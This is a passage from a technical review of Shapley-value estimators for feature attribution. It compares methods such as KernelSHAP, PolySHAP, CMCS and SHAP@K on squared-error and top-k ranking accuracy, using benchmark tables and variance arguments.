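| Estate | 15 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Image, 3 × 3 patches | 9 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Film reviews | 14 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| IL60 (synthetic) | 60 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | – | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
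| NHANES | 79 | 3.1 × 10⁻³ | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | – | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Crime | 101 | 0.64 | 0.57 | – | 0.60 |

On the three small tables, order 3 reduces KernelSHAP's MSE by factors of about 60 to 1,900. On the image patches and the reviews, it reduces the MSE by only a fifth to a quarter. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that RegressionMSR has an advantage on the tabular games, where the models are themselves made of trees. But this advantage can't fully explain the results, because RegressionMSR has a higher MSE than order 3 on the small tables and a lower one on the image and review models, which are neural networks.

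Higher orders also improve Precision@5, but the methods are harder to tell apart. Precision is very high on the small tabular games, while reaching similar precision on the image, text and high-dimensional games takes larger budgets.

The gap bound helps to explain this pattern. It guarantees the right top five whenever the gap at k = 5 is larger than √(2d · MSE). With the average MSEs from the table, the required gaps, in units of the model's output, are:

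| Game | KernelSHAP | PolySHAP, order 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.0094 | 0.0008 |
| Adult | 0.0018 | 0.0002 |
| Estate | 0.039 | 0.0009 |
| Image, 3 × 3 patches | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| Film reviews | 0.053 | 0.046 |

Prices in the Housing data are in units of 100,000 dollars, so KernelSHAP is sure to find the top five features for a typical prediction if the attributions of the fifth and sixth differ by more than about 940 dollars. Order 3 lowers this threshold to 80 dollars. Its MSE is almost 140 times smaller than KernelSHAP's, but it can correct KernelSHAP's top-five list only when the gap is below about 940 dollars, and even then the list may already be right.

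On the image patches and reviews, both methods need a similar gap. Their lists may still contain mistakes, but order 3 is not accurate enough to correct many more of them than KernelSHAP does. Precision@5 therefore differs little between the methods, on small tables because most lists are already correct, and on images and text because the two methods have similar errors. Neither case is a reversal, in which the method with the larger MSE finds more of the top features.

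### Spearman correlation with 60 or more features

The clear disagreement in the PolySHAP results is between the two ranking scores, Spearman correlation and Precision@5. Without pairing, the baselines clearly beat PolySHAP on Spearman correlation in games with 60 or more features, although PolySHAP does very well on Precision@5. Fumagalli and colleagues conjecture that features with small absolute Shapley values mainly cause the difference.

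The arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose an estimate ranks the top five features perfectly and puts the other n = d − 5 in random order. Its average Spearman correlation is

$$1-\frac{n(n^2-1)}{d(d^2-1)}.$$

If an estimate ranks the top five features correctly and orders the rest at random, its expected Spearman correlation is 0.95 with 8 features, 0.23 with 60 and 0.14 with 101, even though its Precision@5 is 1 in every case. Conversely, an estimate for 101 features that swaps the top five with the next five and ranks the rest correctly has a Spearman correlation of 0.9985 but a Precision@5 of 0.

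PolySHAP might misorder the small features because its estimates are noisy, as the MSEs suggest. NHANES has 79 features, so order 2 requires 3,160 coefficients. At a budget of 3,174 evaluations, the regression has almost as many unknowns as observations, and without pairing its MSE is 0.24, about 20 times KernelSHAP's. With only half of the products, the MSE drops to 0.005. The noise from fitting so many coefficients can easily reorder features with nearly equal scores while leaving the strongest ones on top.

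Permutation sampling also has an advantage at the bottom of the ranking, because it gives a score of exactly zero to any feature the model never uses. Adding such a feature never changes the output, whatever the sample. A regression on a small sample usually gives the feature a small positive or negative score instead. Forests often ignore some columns of a wide table, so this may add to PolySHAP's disadvantage.

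With paired sampling, PolySHAP and RegressionMSR are the best methods on Spearman correlation too, so the disagreement seems to depend heavily on noise that pairing removes. Without pairing, PolySHAP has a low Spearman correlation. That is no reason for someone who reads only the top five features to reject the method, but it matters more to someone who wants to find the unimportant features and drop them from the model.

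### Separating the type of model from the number of features

The benchmark's Adult (tabular), ResNet18 (image) and film review (text) games have 14 features each. In all three, a random list of five features has an average Precision@5 of 0.36, and the same budget covers the same share of coalitions. The image and text games are still harder than Adult by Precision@5. The game with 3 × 3 image patches is also among the harder ones, although its nine features raise the chance level to 0.56. These differences therefore can't be explained by chance or the number of features.

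The wide tables are hard for another reason, which is that they have 60 to 101 features. With that many, a random list scores between 0.05 and 0.08, and the budget covers a negligible share of the coalitions. These games use the same type of model as the small tables, so comparing the two shows the effect of the number of features more than the effect of tabular data.

Fumagalli and colleagues' OddSHAP experiments give another comparison at similar sizes. OddSHAP fits boosted trees to paired samples, uses them to find the most important interactions among odd numbers of features, and includes these in the regression. Leverage SHAP is the same regression without the interactions. The two tables in this comparison use boosted trees and marginal removal instead of the random forests and path-dependent removal of the PolySHAP benchmark. At about 100 evaluations per feature (somewhat fewer on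 Cancer), the average MSEs are:

| Game | Features | Leverage SHAP | OddSHAP | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 14 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 times |
| Image, 4 × 4 patches | 16 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 times |
| Estate | 15 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 670 times |
| Cancer | 30 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.6 times |

Estate again improves by a factor of hundreds while the text and image games hardly change, so path-dependent removal is not the cause. Fumagalli and colleagues find that the games differ in their interactions. They divide each game into contributions from groups of features and measure how much of the total comes from groups of each size. Groups of more than five features contribute almost nothing in the tree models but still contribute substantially in DistilBERT and the vision transformer.

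The estimator FFD-RD evaluates a fixed, planned set of coalitions and assumes that interactions among five or more features are zero. On Cancer its MSE is 6.4 × 10⁻⁷, less than a sixth of OddSHAP's. But its MSE on the reviews is 0.0016, about 35 times OddSHAP's, and on the image patches it is about 40 times as high.

These comparisons still can't separate the effect of data type from that of model type, since every tabular game uses a tree model and every image or text game uses a neural network. A neural network trained on tabular data might behave more like DistilBERT than like a forest.

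The gaps between reference values are also unknown. The harder games may have lower Precision@5 because the estimates are noisier, because the fifth and sixth features are closer together, or both. Raw MSEs can't distinguish these explanations, because each game has its own output scale. A benchmark could report the gap at k = 5 divided by √(2d · MSE) for every prediction. When this ratio is above 1, the top-five list is guaranteed to be correct. A low median ratio would identify games in which narrow gaps or large errors allow mistakes. Anyone can calculate the gaps for the shapiq image and text games, because their exact values are available.

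### One hundred games in shapiq

Muschalik and colleagues (2024) compared estimators on all 100 benchmark games in shapiq, using MSE, Precision@5 and mean absolute error (MAE), which averages the sizes of the errors without squaring them. MAE gives less weight to large errors than MSE does but, like MSE, it measures closeness rather than ranking.

The best estimator depends strongly on the application:

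| Application | What plays the part of the features | Leading estimators |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining single predictions | Columns, image regions or words | KernelSHAP and related regressions |
| Explaining a model's uncertainty | Columns | KernelSHAP and related regressions |
| Measuring feature importance without labels | Columns | KernelSHAP and related regressions |
| Valuing training data | Data points or groups of them | SVARM and its extension SVARM-IQ |
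| Choosing models for an ensemble | Models | SVARM and its extension SVARM-IQ |

Muschalik and colleagues describe these two families as leading on both MSE and Precision@5. They name no estimator that leads on one score but lags on the other, and they draw no separate conclusion from MAE. Permutation sampling ranks in the middle, along with several other methods that average sampled effects.

They attribute the pattern to coalition size. A model trained on more data usually performs better, so the number of data points in a coalition predicts much of its output. SVARM benefits because it groups coalitions by size. In explanations of a single prediction, the output can jump as soon as one particular feature appears, so size predicts much less. The regressions also lose accuracy when interactions among many features dominate, which is more common in the games about training data.

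Only 24 of the benchmark's 100 games explain single predictions of models trained on real data. Of these, 20 use tables, three use images and one uses text, so the overall count of winners is weak evidence about images and almost no evidence about text. Three of the California Housing games use a neural network on a table. Comparing them with the matching tree games could help separate the effect of model type from that of data type.

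Later studies often reuse these games. The PolySHAP and OddSHAP experiments take their film reviews and most or all of their image games from shapiq. Fumagalli also co-wrote the shapiq, PolySHAP, OddSHAP and ShapleyOG papers. Agreement between these papers shows that the results are repeatable on these games, but it is weaker evidence about other images, texts and models.

### What comparisons by squared error leave open

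There is less evidence on how well the newest estimators rank features. Fumagalli and colleagues evaluate OddSHAP only by MSE. OddSHAP has the best average rank in their results, 1.50, but that rank compares the methods by MSE and doesn't measure how well they order the features.

Even under MSE, the ranking of estimators can depend on whether the errors are summarized by their mean or their median. On Crime, RegressionMSR has a lower mean MSE than Leverage SHAP (0.56 against 0.75) but a higher median (0.36 against 0.27). Leverage SHAP is more accurate on a typical prediction but less accurate on a few difficult ones. Since Precision@5 gives each prediction's top-five list equal weight, Leverage SHAP could well have the higher Precision@5, but the MSEs are not enough to confirm this.

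OddSHAP's mean MSE on Crime is 0.13, almost six times lower than Leverage SHAP's. By the gap bound, OddSHAP is guaranteed to find the right top five features if the gap is above 5.1 in units of the model's output, while Leverage SHAP has this guarantee only above 12.3. If most predictions have gaps between these values, OddSHAP may correct many of Leverage SHAP's top-five lists. If most gaps are larger than 12.3, both methods find the right features, and if most are well below 5.1, both may make mistakes.

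Rundel and colleagues (November 2026) compare ShapleyOG with six other estimators on 15 games with 13 to 111 features, and measure accuracy by NMSE. Averaged over games, ShapleyOG has the lowest error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, and it sometimes needs only about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. Its average rank by NMSE varies between games (1 is best):

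| Game | Features | 256 evaluations | 1,024 evaluations | 8,192 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 14 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| ResNet18 | 14 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Adult | 14 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Vision transformer, 4 × 4 patches | 16 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| DINOv2, a newer vision model | 16 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Crime | 101 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the three games with 14 features, ShapleyOG improves relative to the other methods on the reviews as the budget grows, falls behind on Adult, and leads at every budget on ResNet18. Results on the two vision transformers also differ from those on ResNet18, so findings for one image model may not carry over to another. Some of the tabular games use TabPFN-3, a neural network for tables, so they could help test whether the type of data or the type of model matters more.

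NMSE does limit how much value a wrong list can lose. Let L be the square root of the sum of the squared reference values. The value bound from Cossock and Zhang's theorem then becomes

$$\text{value lost}\ \le\ L\sqrt{2k\cdot\text{NMSE}}.$$

On the image game where ShapleyOG's NMSE fell from 0.0018 to 0.000033, the largest possible loss for a top-five list fell from 13 to 1.8 percent of L. That may be enough for a user who cares only about the total value of the listed features, but it doesn't show how many of the five are correct.

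ShapleyOG also isn't designed specifically to separate the top five features from the rest, because it chooses the pair of coalitions that should most reduce its uncertainty about all the attributions together. If the uncertainties are independent, halving the uncertainty about the 80th-ranked feature counts as much as halving it for the fifth. An estimator designed to identify the top five correctly would spend more of its budget on features near the cutoff.

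Few published tables report both closeness and ranking. In the clearest reversal, from 2021, Pölsterl and colleagues' SVEHNN ranked features better than sampling despite a higher MSE, though this was measured over the complete ranking, not the top five. In the 2026 study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, the two criteria agreed on which versions of the Shapley value were hardest to estimate. These examples and the PolySHAP results show that the criteria can agree on broad patterns and still differ on close comparisons, but there are too few of them to estimate how often reversals happen.

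### Small models and short inputs

The image and text models in these benchmarks are small by current standards. ResNet18 has about 12 million parameters, DistilBERT about 66 million and the vision transformer in the CIFAR-10 game about 86 million, while the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more.

The inputs are small too. A vision transformer of this kind normally divides a picture into 196 patches, but the benchmarks merge these into 9 or 16 regions so that they can evaluate every coalition. Merging can also affect the ranking. If an important object covers parts of several regions, its effect is divided among them, and a finer division could produce a different top five.

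A 14-word excerpt has 16,384 coalitions, but a one-page document has far too many to enumerate. Precision@5 would also be a stricter test on a 500-word text, where a random list of five words scores only 0.01 on average. Longer texts may contain many words with nearly equal effects, which would narrow the gaps, or a few decisive words, which would widen them. We can't tell from results on short film reviews which is more common in the long inputs people give to large language models.

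## Estimating when only the top features matter

The estimators compared so far treat all attributions alike, but other methods are designed for users who need only the top k features. Some sample so that errors cancel when two features are compared. Others use most of their samples on features ranked near the top-k cutoff, and some do both.

### Errors that cancel in a comparison

Kolpaczki and colleagues (2025) use a simple family of estimators to explain how errors cancel. Each estimator runs M independent rounds. In each round, it measures every feature's effect, which is the change in output when the feature joins a random coalition. The coalitions are drawn so that the average effect equals the Shapley value. The estimate is the mean effect over all rounds. Permutation sampling belongs to this family and uses one random order per round.

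Let σᵢ² be the variance of feature i's effect in a single round. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{MSE}]=\frac{1}{dM}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^2.$$

The variances depend only on the game. It makes no difference to the MSE whether the features share a coalition within a round or each get their own. For the ranking it does matter, because the order of two features depends on the difference between their estimates. In one round, the variance of that difference is

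$$\sigma_{ij}^2=\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2-2\,\text{Cov}_{ij}.$$

If the estimates for features i and j tend to be too high in the same rounds, their covariance is positive and much of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

Theorem 4.1 in the paper turns this into a guarantee about the inclusion-exclusion error, the largest amount by which a wrongly included or excluded feature misses the border. Let $\mathcal{K}_\varepsilon$ be all lists of k features whose inclusion-exclusion error is at most ε, and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probability that the estimator returns one of these lists is at least

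$$\sum_{K\in\mathcal{K}_\varepsilon}\Big[1-\sum_{i\in K,\;j\notin K}\Phi\Big(\sqrt{M}\,\frac{\phi_j-\phi_i}{\sigma_{ij}}\Big)\Big].$$

Each Φ term is the chance that an unlisted feature j overtakes a listed feature i. For each acceptable list, the theorem subtracts the sum of these chances from 1, then adds the results across all acceptable lists. To keep the chance of a particular swap constant, the number of rounds must be proportional to σᵢⱼ² divided by the squared gap between the two features. Halving the variance of the difference therefore halves the number of rounds needed.

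The proof assumes that the estimated differences are normally distributed, which is only roughly true after a few rounds. The bound also fails when features tie, as the next example shows.

### Measuring every feature against the same coalition

Comparable Marginal Contributions Sampling (CMCS), the method that Kolpaczki and colleagues propose, creates positive correlation by using one coalition for all features:

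1. Draw a size from 0 to d, each equally likely, and then a random coalition S of that size.
2. Evaluate v(S).
3. For each feature in S, evaluate S without it. For each feature outside S, evaluate S with it added. The output with the feature minus the output without it is the feature's effect.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, average the effects and return the k features with the highest averages.

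Each round takes d + 1 evaluations and gives d effects, whereas measuring each effect separately would take 2d evaluations. The estimates are unbiased because a coalition without feature i can come up either as S itself or as S with i removed, and the two probabilities add up to the coalition's weight in the Shapley formula.

In a four-feature game whose output is 1 when all four features are present and 0 otherwise, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4. (The preprint misprints the general formula as 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of features, and Kolpaczki and colleagues correct it to 1/n in the published version.) In each round, a feature's effect is 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0, so the effect's variance is 3/16 = 0.1875 under all three sampling schemes below.

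| Scheme | Variance of one effect | Covariance of two effects | Variance of the difference | Evaluations per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.1875 | −0.0625 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Independent sampling | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.375 | 8 |
| CMCS | 0.1875 | 0.1375 | 0.1 | 5 |

In permutation sampling, the feature that joins last gets 1 and the others get 0, so one feature scores high only when the rest score low. In CMCS, all four features get 1 if S is the full coalition, which happens with probability 0.2. Two features get different scores only if S lacks exactly one feature and that feature is one of the two, which happens with probability 0.1.

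With 40 evaluations, permutation sampling completes ten rounds, independent sampling five and CMCS eight, so the variances of the estimated differences are 0.05, 0.075 and 0.0125 respectively. Permutation sampling has a lower variance than independent sampling at an equal budget, even though its variance per round is higher.

Much of CMCS's error is shared by all features. Enforcing efficiency removes this shared error and lowers the per-round MSE from 0.1875 to 0.0375. Permutation sampling's MSE stays at 0.1875 because its scores already add up to the right total.

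All four features tie in this game, so every list is correct and the example illustrates only the variances. The theorem's bound is also uninformative here. For k = 1, each of the four lists contributes 1 − 3 × ½ = −½, which gives a lower bound of −2 on the probability of a correct list, although that probability is 1.

The flat has a ranking to get right. CMCS can draw eight coalitions, with these results:

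| Coalition drawn | Probability | Floor area | District | Balcony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/12 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 | 1/12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 13 | 1/12 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 23 | 1/12 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 123 | 1/4 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Average | | 16/3 | 10/3 | 1/3 |

A single round of CMCS puts the district ahead of floor area with probability 1/12, compared with 1/3 for a single random order in permutation sampling. The effects of floor area and district each have a variance of 1.89 under both methods, but the variance of their difference is 2.17 for CMCS and 7.33 for permutation sampling. By the theorem's formula, permutation sampling needs about 3.4 times as many rounds for the same confidence that floor area comes first.

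Kolpaczki and colleagues conjecture that CMCS usually produces positive correlation, and expect it especially when a feature's effect depends on the size of the coalition. There are exceptions, such as a small decision tree that uses feature 1 when feature 3 is present and feature 2 when feature 3 is absent. Every round of CMCS then gives one of features 1 and 2 an effect of 1 and the other an effect of 0. The variance of their difference is 1, compared with 2/3 for permutation sampling and 1/2 for independent sampling.

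Averaged over all pairs of features, CMCS estimates the differences between features at least as accurately per round as permutation sampling. The two methods have the same variance for each single feature, but permutation sampling has no error shared across features, so by the pairwise-difference identity all of its MSE is error in the differences. However, a top-k list depends on the pairs at the border between included and excluded features, and CMCS may do worse on those pairs.

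### Spending the budget near the border

In *SHAP@k* (2024), Kariyappa, Tsepenekas and colleagues at JPMorganChase focus on the features whose place in the list is still in doubt. Their motivating case is a lender that must list up to four reasons for refusing an application. The method borrows from research on multi-armed bandits, which studies how to find the best-paying slot machines with as few pulls as possible. Here each feature is a machine and each sampled effect is a payout.

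The user chooses an accuracy ε and a permitted failure rate δ. The aim is a list whose inclusion-exclusion error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. After Tᵢ samples with standard deviation σᵢ, feature i has the confidence interval

$$\hat\phi_i\pm Z\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{T_i}},$$

where Z is the normal critical value that lets a single interval fail with probability δ/d. All d intervals then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm, SamplingSHAP@K, proceeds as follows:

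1. Sample a minimum number of effects for every feature.
2. Divide the features into the k with the highest estimates and the rest.
3. In the top group, find the feature h whose interval reaches lowest. In the other group, find the feature ℓ whose interval reaches highest.
4. If the top of ℓ's interval is at most ε above the bottom of h's, stop and return the top group.
5. Otherwise sample one more effect for h and one for ℓ, update their intervals and go back to step 2.

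In the six-feature example with k = 2 and ε = 0.01, suppose the estimates equal the reference values and every interval is ±0.05. Feature 2's interval extends down to 0.25 and feature 3's up to 0.33, so sampling continues on these two. It stops once both intervals have shrunk to ±0.015. The other four can stay at ±0.05 because none of them comes near the border.

A simpler rule would sample until every interval is at most ε wide, here ±0.005. Interval width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so this rule would need nine times as many samples for features 2 and 3 and 100 times as many for the rest.

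KernelSHAP can use the same stopping rule, because there are formulas for the variance of its estimates. It cannot single out two features for more sampling, since its regression estimates all of them together. Kariyappa and colleagues tested both versions on a neural network's refusals, with k = 4, ε = 0.005 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The average numbers of evaluations were:

| Dataset | Features | SamplingSHAP, all intervals narrow | SamplingSHAP@K | KernelSHAP, all intervals narrow | KernelSHAP@K |
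|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 61 | 2,082,265 | 52,047 | 1,171,116 | 96,599 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11 | 108,292 | 4,328 | 45,457 | 7,804 |
| HELOC | 23 | 748,727 | 25,471 | 398,983 | 39,610 |
| UCI Credit | 15 | 246,052 | 16,662 | 165,558 | 21,807 |

On every dataset, KernelSHAP needs fewer evaluations than SamplingSHAP with the simple rule but more with the new one. This order may not be robust, since Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2023) reported 7,275 evaluations for KernelSHAP@K on UCI Credit and 14,485 for SamplingSHAP@K in the preprint of the same name.

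A user who also needs the right order within the list can add a second stage, which keeps sampling until neighbouring features' intervals overlap by no more than ε. With this stage, SamplingSHAP@K needed 15 to 120 percent more computation on these datasets.

Kolpaczki and colleagues combine this focus with shared coalitions in two ways. CMCS@K begins with some ordinary rounds of CMCS (30 in their experiments) and then, like SHAP@K, measures only h and ℓ, but against the same coalition. Greedy CMCS selects a larger group of features in each round:

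1. Start with ordinary CMCS rounds for all features.
2. For every pair of one feature inside the current top k and one outside, take the rounds that measured both. From the mean and the variance of the difference in those rounds, estimate the probability that the pair is in the wrong order.
3. Select pairs at random, with a chance that rises from 0 for the safest pair to 1 for the most doubtful.
4. Draw a new coalition, measure the effects of all features in the selected pairs against it, and update every pair among them.
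5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

The formula in the paper's main text is the one to use when implementing Greedy CMCS, because the pseudocode sums the differences instead of averaging them.

### Testing whether a ranking is stable

SHAP@K accepts a wrong feature if it is within ε of the border. Goldwasser and Hooker instead test whether the ranking is exactly right, with an error rate of at most α. Their tests also work on existing attributions, as long as each score has a standard error.

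The basic test asks whether the feature with the highest estimate really has the highest value. An ordinary test would be too lenient, because the feature was chosen for its high estimate. Goldwasser and Hooker correct for this by calculating how often a winner would lead by so much if it were actually tied with a competitor. When the runner-up is the closest challenger, the p-value is the same as in a two-sided z-test:

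$$p=2\Big[1-\Phi\Big(\frac{\hat\phi_1-\hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\Big)\Big],$$

with s₁ and s₂ for the standard errors.

The procedure tests a ranking by comparing the first-ranked feature with all lower-ranked features, then the second with those below it, and so on until a test fails. In the six-feature example with standard errors of 0.05, feature 1 passes with p = 0.005. Feature 2 fails against feature 3 with p = 0.78, so only first place is confirmed. Confirming second place at α = 0.05 would take about 48 times as many samples. A second procedure ignores the order within the top k and tests each of those features only against the features outside the top k.

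A user might be tempted to add samples until the test succeeds. But every extra look at the data is another chance of a false positive, so the error rate would exceed α. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two remedies:

- **SPRT-SHAP** uses the sequential probability ratio test, a test from the 1940s that stays valid however often it is repeated. It works with KernelSHAP.
- **StableSHAP** samples each feature separately. When a pair fails the test, it discards both features' samples, estimates how many a successful test would need, and draws that many afresh. A clear winner needs no further samples. In one prediction on the Adult data, marital status led by so much that StableSHAP used only the initial 100 samples for it.

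SHAP@K has the same problem with repeated checks. Its intervals are valid for a number of samples fixed in advance, but the algorithm checks them after every new pair of samples, and the allowance of δ/d per feature doesn't cover that. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the true failure rate could be many times higher than stated and still be small, but with δ = 0.01 the difference could matter. StableSHAP draws fresh samples for each test, so each test is valid on its own, but a pair of features that needs several attempts still has several chances of passing wrongly.

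Goldwasser and Hooker ran the tests on 30 predictions from each of five datasets, 50 times per prediction, and treated the most common ranking as correct. Even on the worst prediction, the tests confirmed a wrong ranking or set in at most a fraction α of runs. StableSHAP reached this limit in some settings, with errors in 10 percent of runs at α = 0.1 and 20 percent at α = 0.2. SPRT-SHAP made fewer errors but often ran out of budget. It could confirm the order of the top five features on all 30 predictions for only one dataset, at α = 0.2.

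The tests also show that ordinary rankings are fragile. On German Credit with α = 0.05, they could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the predictions.

All of these tests treat the estimates as independent, so they ignore the covariance from Theorem 4.1. When the correlation is positive, as it usually is with CMCS, the true variance of a difference is smaller than the variance used in the test, so the test is too strict. With ordinary permutation sampling, the true variance is larger on average by a factor of d/(d − 1), so the test is slightly too lenient. Goldwasser and Hooker avoid this in StableSHAP by drawing separate coalitions for each feature, and they found no excess errors with KernelSHAP.

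Chen, Tang and Allen (2025), in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*, object that real importance scores rarely satisfy the assumptions of normality and independence. Their method, RAMPART, ranks features by their overall importance to a model, for example to choose a few dozen genetic variants for laboratory tests. It trains many models on small random subsets of the rows and columns, averages each feature's rank, drops the lower-ranked half of the features and repeats the process with the rest. With 1,000 features and k = 10, it runs six rounds, the last of which ranks about 31 features.

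RAMPART assumes, among other things, that a more important feature outranks a less important one more than half the time when both are in the same subset. It also trains new models, so it cannot explain an existing model's predictions.

### Where targeted methods beat general ones

Kolpaczki and colleagues evaluated the same estimators by MSE and by inclusion-exclusion error, averaging over 1,000 runs and using exact Shapley values as the reference. Permutation sampling and CMCS had nearly the same MSE, as expected from the formula. With 14 features, CMCS's MSE should be about 7 percent higher because of the extra evaluation per round. But CMCS had a much smaller inclusion-exclusion error. Since the two methods get almost the same number of effects from a budget, the difference must come mainly from the correlation.

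The criteria do disagree here, but enforcing efficiency would probably have removed the disagreement. The correction would lower the MSE of CMCS but not that of permutation sampling, so CMCS would have done better on both measures. Anyone who compares estimators by MSE can avoid this problem by subtracting the shared error first.

KernelSHAP and Stratified SVARM, two general estimators, were the top two on both measures, but in opposite order. Shared error may also contribute to this difference, because SVARM, unlike KernelSHAP, does not force its scores to add up to the right total.

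Correlation explains only part of CMCS's success. Kolpaczki and colleagues also started from independent sampling and added the components of CMCS one at a time. Using coalitions of the same size for all features reduced the inclusion-exclusion error, and using the same coalition reduced it further, but evaluating that shared coalition only once gave the largest improvement. Focusing on features whose place in the top k was uncertain then halved the error at larger budgets.

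Methods that target the top k features did not clearly beat the general ones. At k = 3, Greedy CMCS and CMCS@K mostly matched KernelSHAP. Stratified SVARM beat them in the global games, where the output is the accuracy of a random forest trained on the coalition's features, but not in explanations of single predictions. Greedy CMCS often led when k was close to half the number of features.

General estimators can match top-k methods because they get more information from each evaluation. SVARM, which Kolpaczki and colleagues introduced in 2024, writes a Shapley value as the average output with the feature minus the average output without it. Its stratified version updates the estimates of all features with every coalition it samples. CMCS needs d + 1 evaluations for one new effect per feature, so it has to compensate by focusing on the right features first. The comparison doesn't include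 the more recent PolySHAP, OddSHAP or ShapleyOG, whose top-k lists might be better still.

Targeted methods have a clearer advantage when the user wants a guarantee. With SHAP@K's stopping rule, k = 5, ε = 0.0005 and δ = 0.01, the average numbers of model calls over 200 runs were:

| Game | Features | Possible coalitions | CMCS | SamplingSHAP@K | CMCS@K | Greedy CMCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
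| Adult (global) | 14 | 16,384 | 137,861 | 38,998 | 30,995 | 39,071 |
| German Credit (global) | 20 | 1,048,576 | 56,738 | 21,939 | 16,437 | 22,327 |
| Bike Sharing (global) | 15 | 32,768 | 13,053 | 4,850 | 3,982 | 8,894 |
| Wine (global) | 13 | 8,192 | 120,859 | 34,953 | 29,913 | 34,265 |
| Adult (single predictions) | 14 | 16,384 | 55,779 | 18,464 | 14,406 | 16,160 |
| ResNet18 images | 14 | 16,384 | 578,670 | 135,851 | 108,267 | 261,586 |
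| Film reviews | 14 | 16,384 | 3,351,274 | 626,346 | 568,261 | 447,252 |

Across all ten games in the experiment, plain CMCS needed 2.6 to 5.9 times as many calls as CMCS@K because it doesn't focus on the top two features. CMCS@K needed 9 to 25 percent fewer calls than SamplingSHAP@K. This second difference is much larger than the standard errors in the global games, but not in the games for single predictions, where the standard errors are much larger.

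The saving probably comes from reusing evaluations. CMCS@K measures two features with three evaluations instead of the four that separate sampling takes, which would save 25 percent. The correlation between the two features' estimates cannot make this rule stop earlier, because the rule uses each feature's own interval. A rule based on the variance of the difference between the estimates could stop much sooner. It would need about 3.5 times fewer CMCS rounds to separate floor area from district in the flat example.

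In six of the ten games, CMCS@K used more calls than there are coalitions. For Adult (global), evaluating all 16,384 coalitions once would have given the exact Shapley values with about half the calls needed for the guarantee. The algorithms can draw the same coalition many times, so storing the outputs would avoid most of the excess calls. Full enumeration is often the better choice with up to about 15 features and a strict ε, but sampling can use fewer calls in larger games, as it did for German Credit, which has 20 features.

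### If the values are needed later

SamplingSHAP@K saves computation by leaving some attributions imprecise. When it stops in the six-feature example, it has estimated the attributions of features 2 and 3 to within 0.015, but that of feature 4, the applicant's age in the earlier lending example, only to within 0.05. Age's reference value is 0.02, so an auditor couldn't tell from such an estimate whether age raised or lowered the score.

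The remaining errors are also partly systematic. If a feature's first few samples are low, it may look safely outside the top k and get no more samples, so its estimate stays too low. Likewise, a feature that looks safely inside because of a few high samples keeps its inflated score.

Enforcing efficiency afterwards helps less than usual. Suppose feature 1, which needed few samples, is 0.06 too high and the other five scores are exact. An equal shift subtracts 0.01 from each score, which lowers the MSE from 0.0006 to 0.0005 but makes the five exact scores wrong. RAMPART goes furthest in favoring ranking over accurate values, since it averages ranks and returns no attribution values.

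Changing k also causes trouble. If a lender has sampled to find the top four features and then wants the top eight, most of the evaluations will have gone to separating fourth place from fifth rather than eighth from ninth. Plain CMCS avoids these problems by measuring every feature equally often, and so does KernelSHAP, which also matched the targeted methods at k = 3. For a user who may need the attribution values later, either is safer than a method that stops as soon as it has identified the top k features.

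## Scoring explanations without exact reference values

MSE and Precision@k need reference values, which are infeasible to compute for long documents, and many explanation methods are not designed to estimate Shapley values. In these cases, testers hide some features, run the model on the rest, and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Some of these tests use the sizes of the scores and others use only their order, so they can rank different methods first, much as MSE and Precision@k do.

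### Tests that use the sizes of the scores

An attribution implies a forecast: if we hide a group of features, the output should fall by the sum of their scores. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the average squared error of that forecast. Their definition covers any random change to the input. If the change is the removal of a random set R of features, it becomes

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\Big(\sum_{i\in R}\hat\phi_i-\big[v(\text{all})-v(\text{all}\setminus R)\big]\Big)^2\Big].$$

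If an attribution satisfies efficiency, the scores of the hidden and visible features add up to a fixed total, so the error for a hidden set is the same size as the error for the visible coalition. If the tester also draws the sets in proportion to KernelSHAP's regression weights, infidelity equals the regression's misfit up to a constant factor. The exact Shapley values then have the lowest infidelity of all attributions that satisfy efficiency, though it is usually above zero. If the tester draws the sets differently, another attribution may score best.

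Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, measure explained variance over masked inputs. Let v̂(S) be the output that the explanation predicts for coalition S. For an additive attribution, this is v(none) plus the scores of the visible features. With v̄ for the average output over all coalitions,

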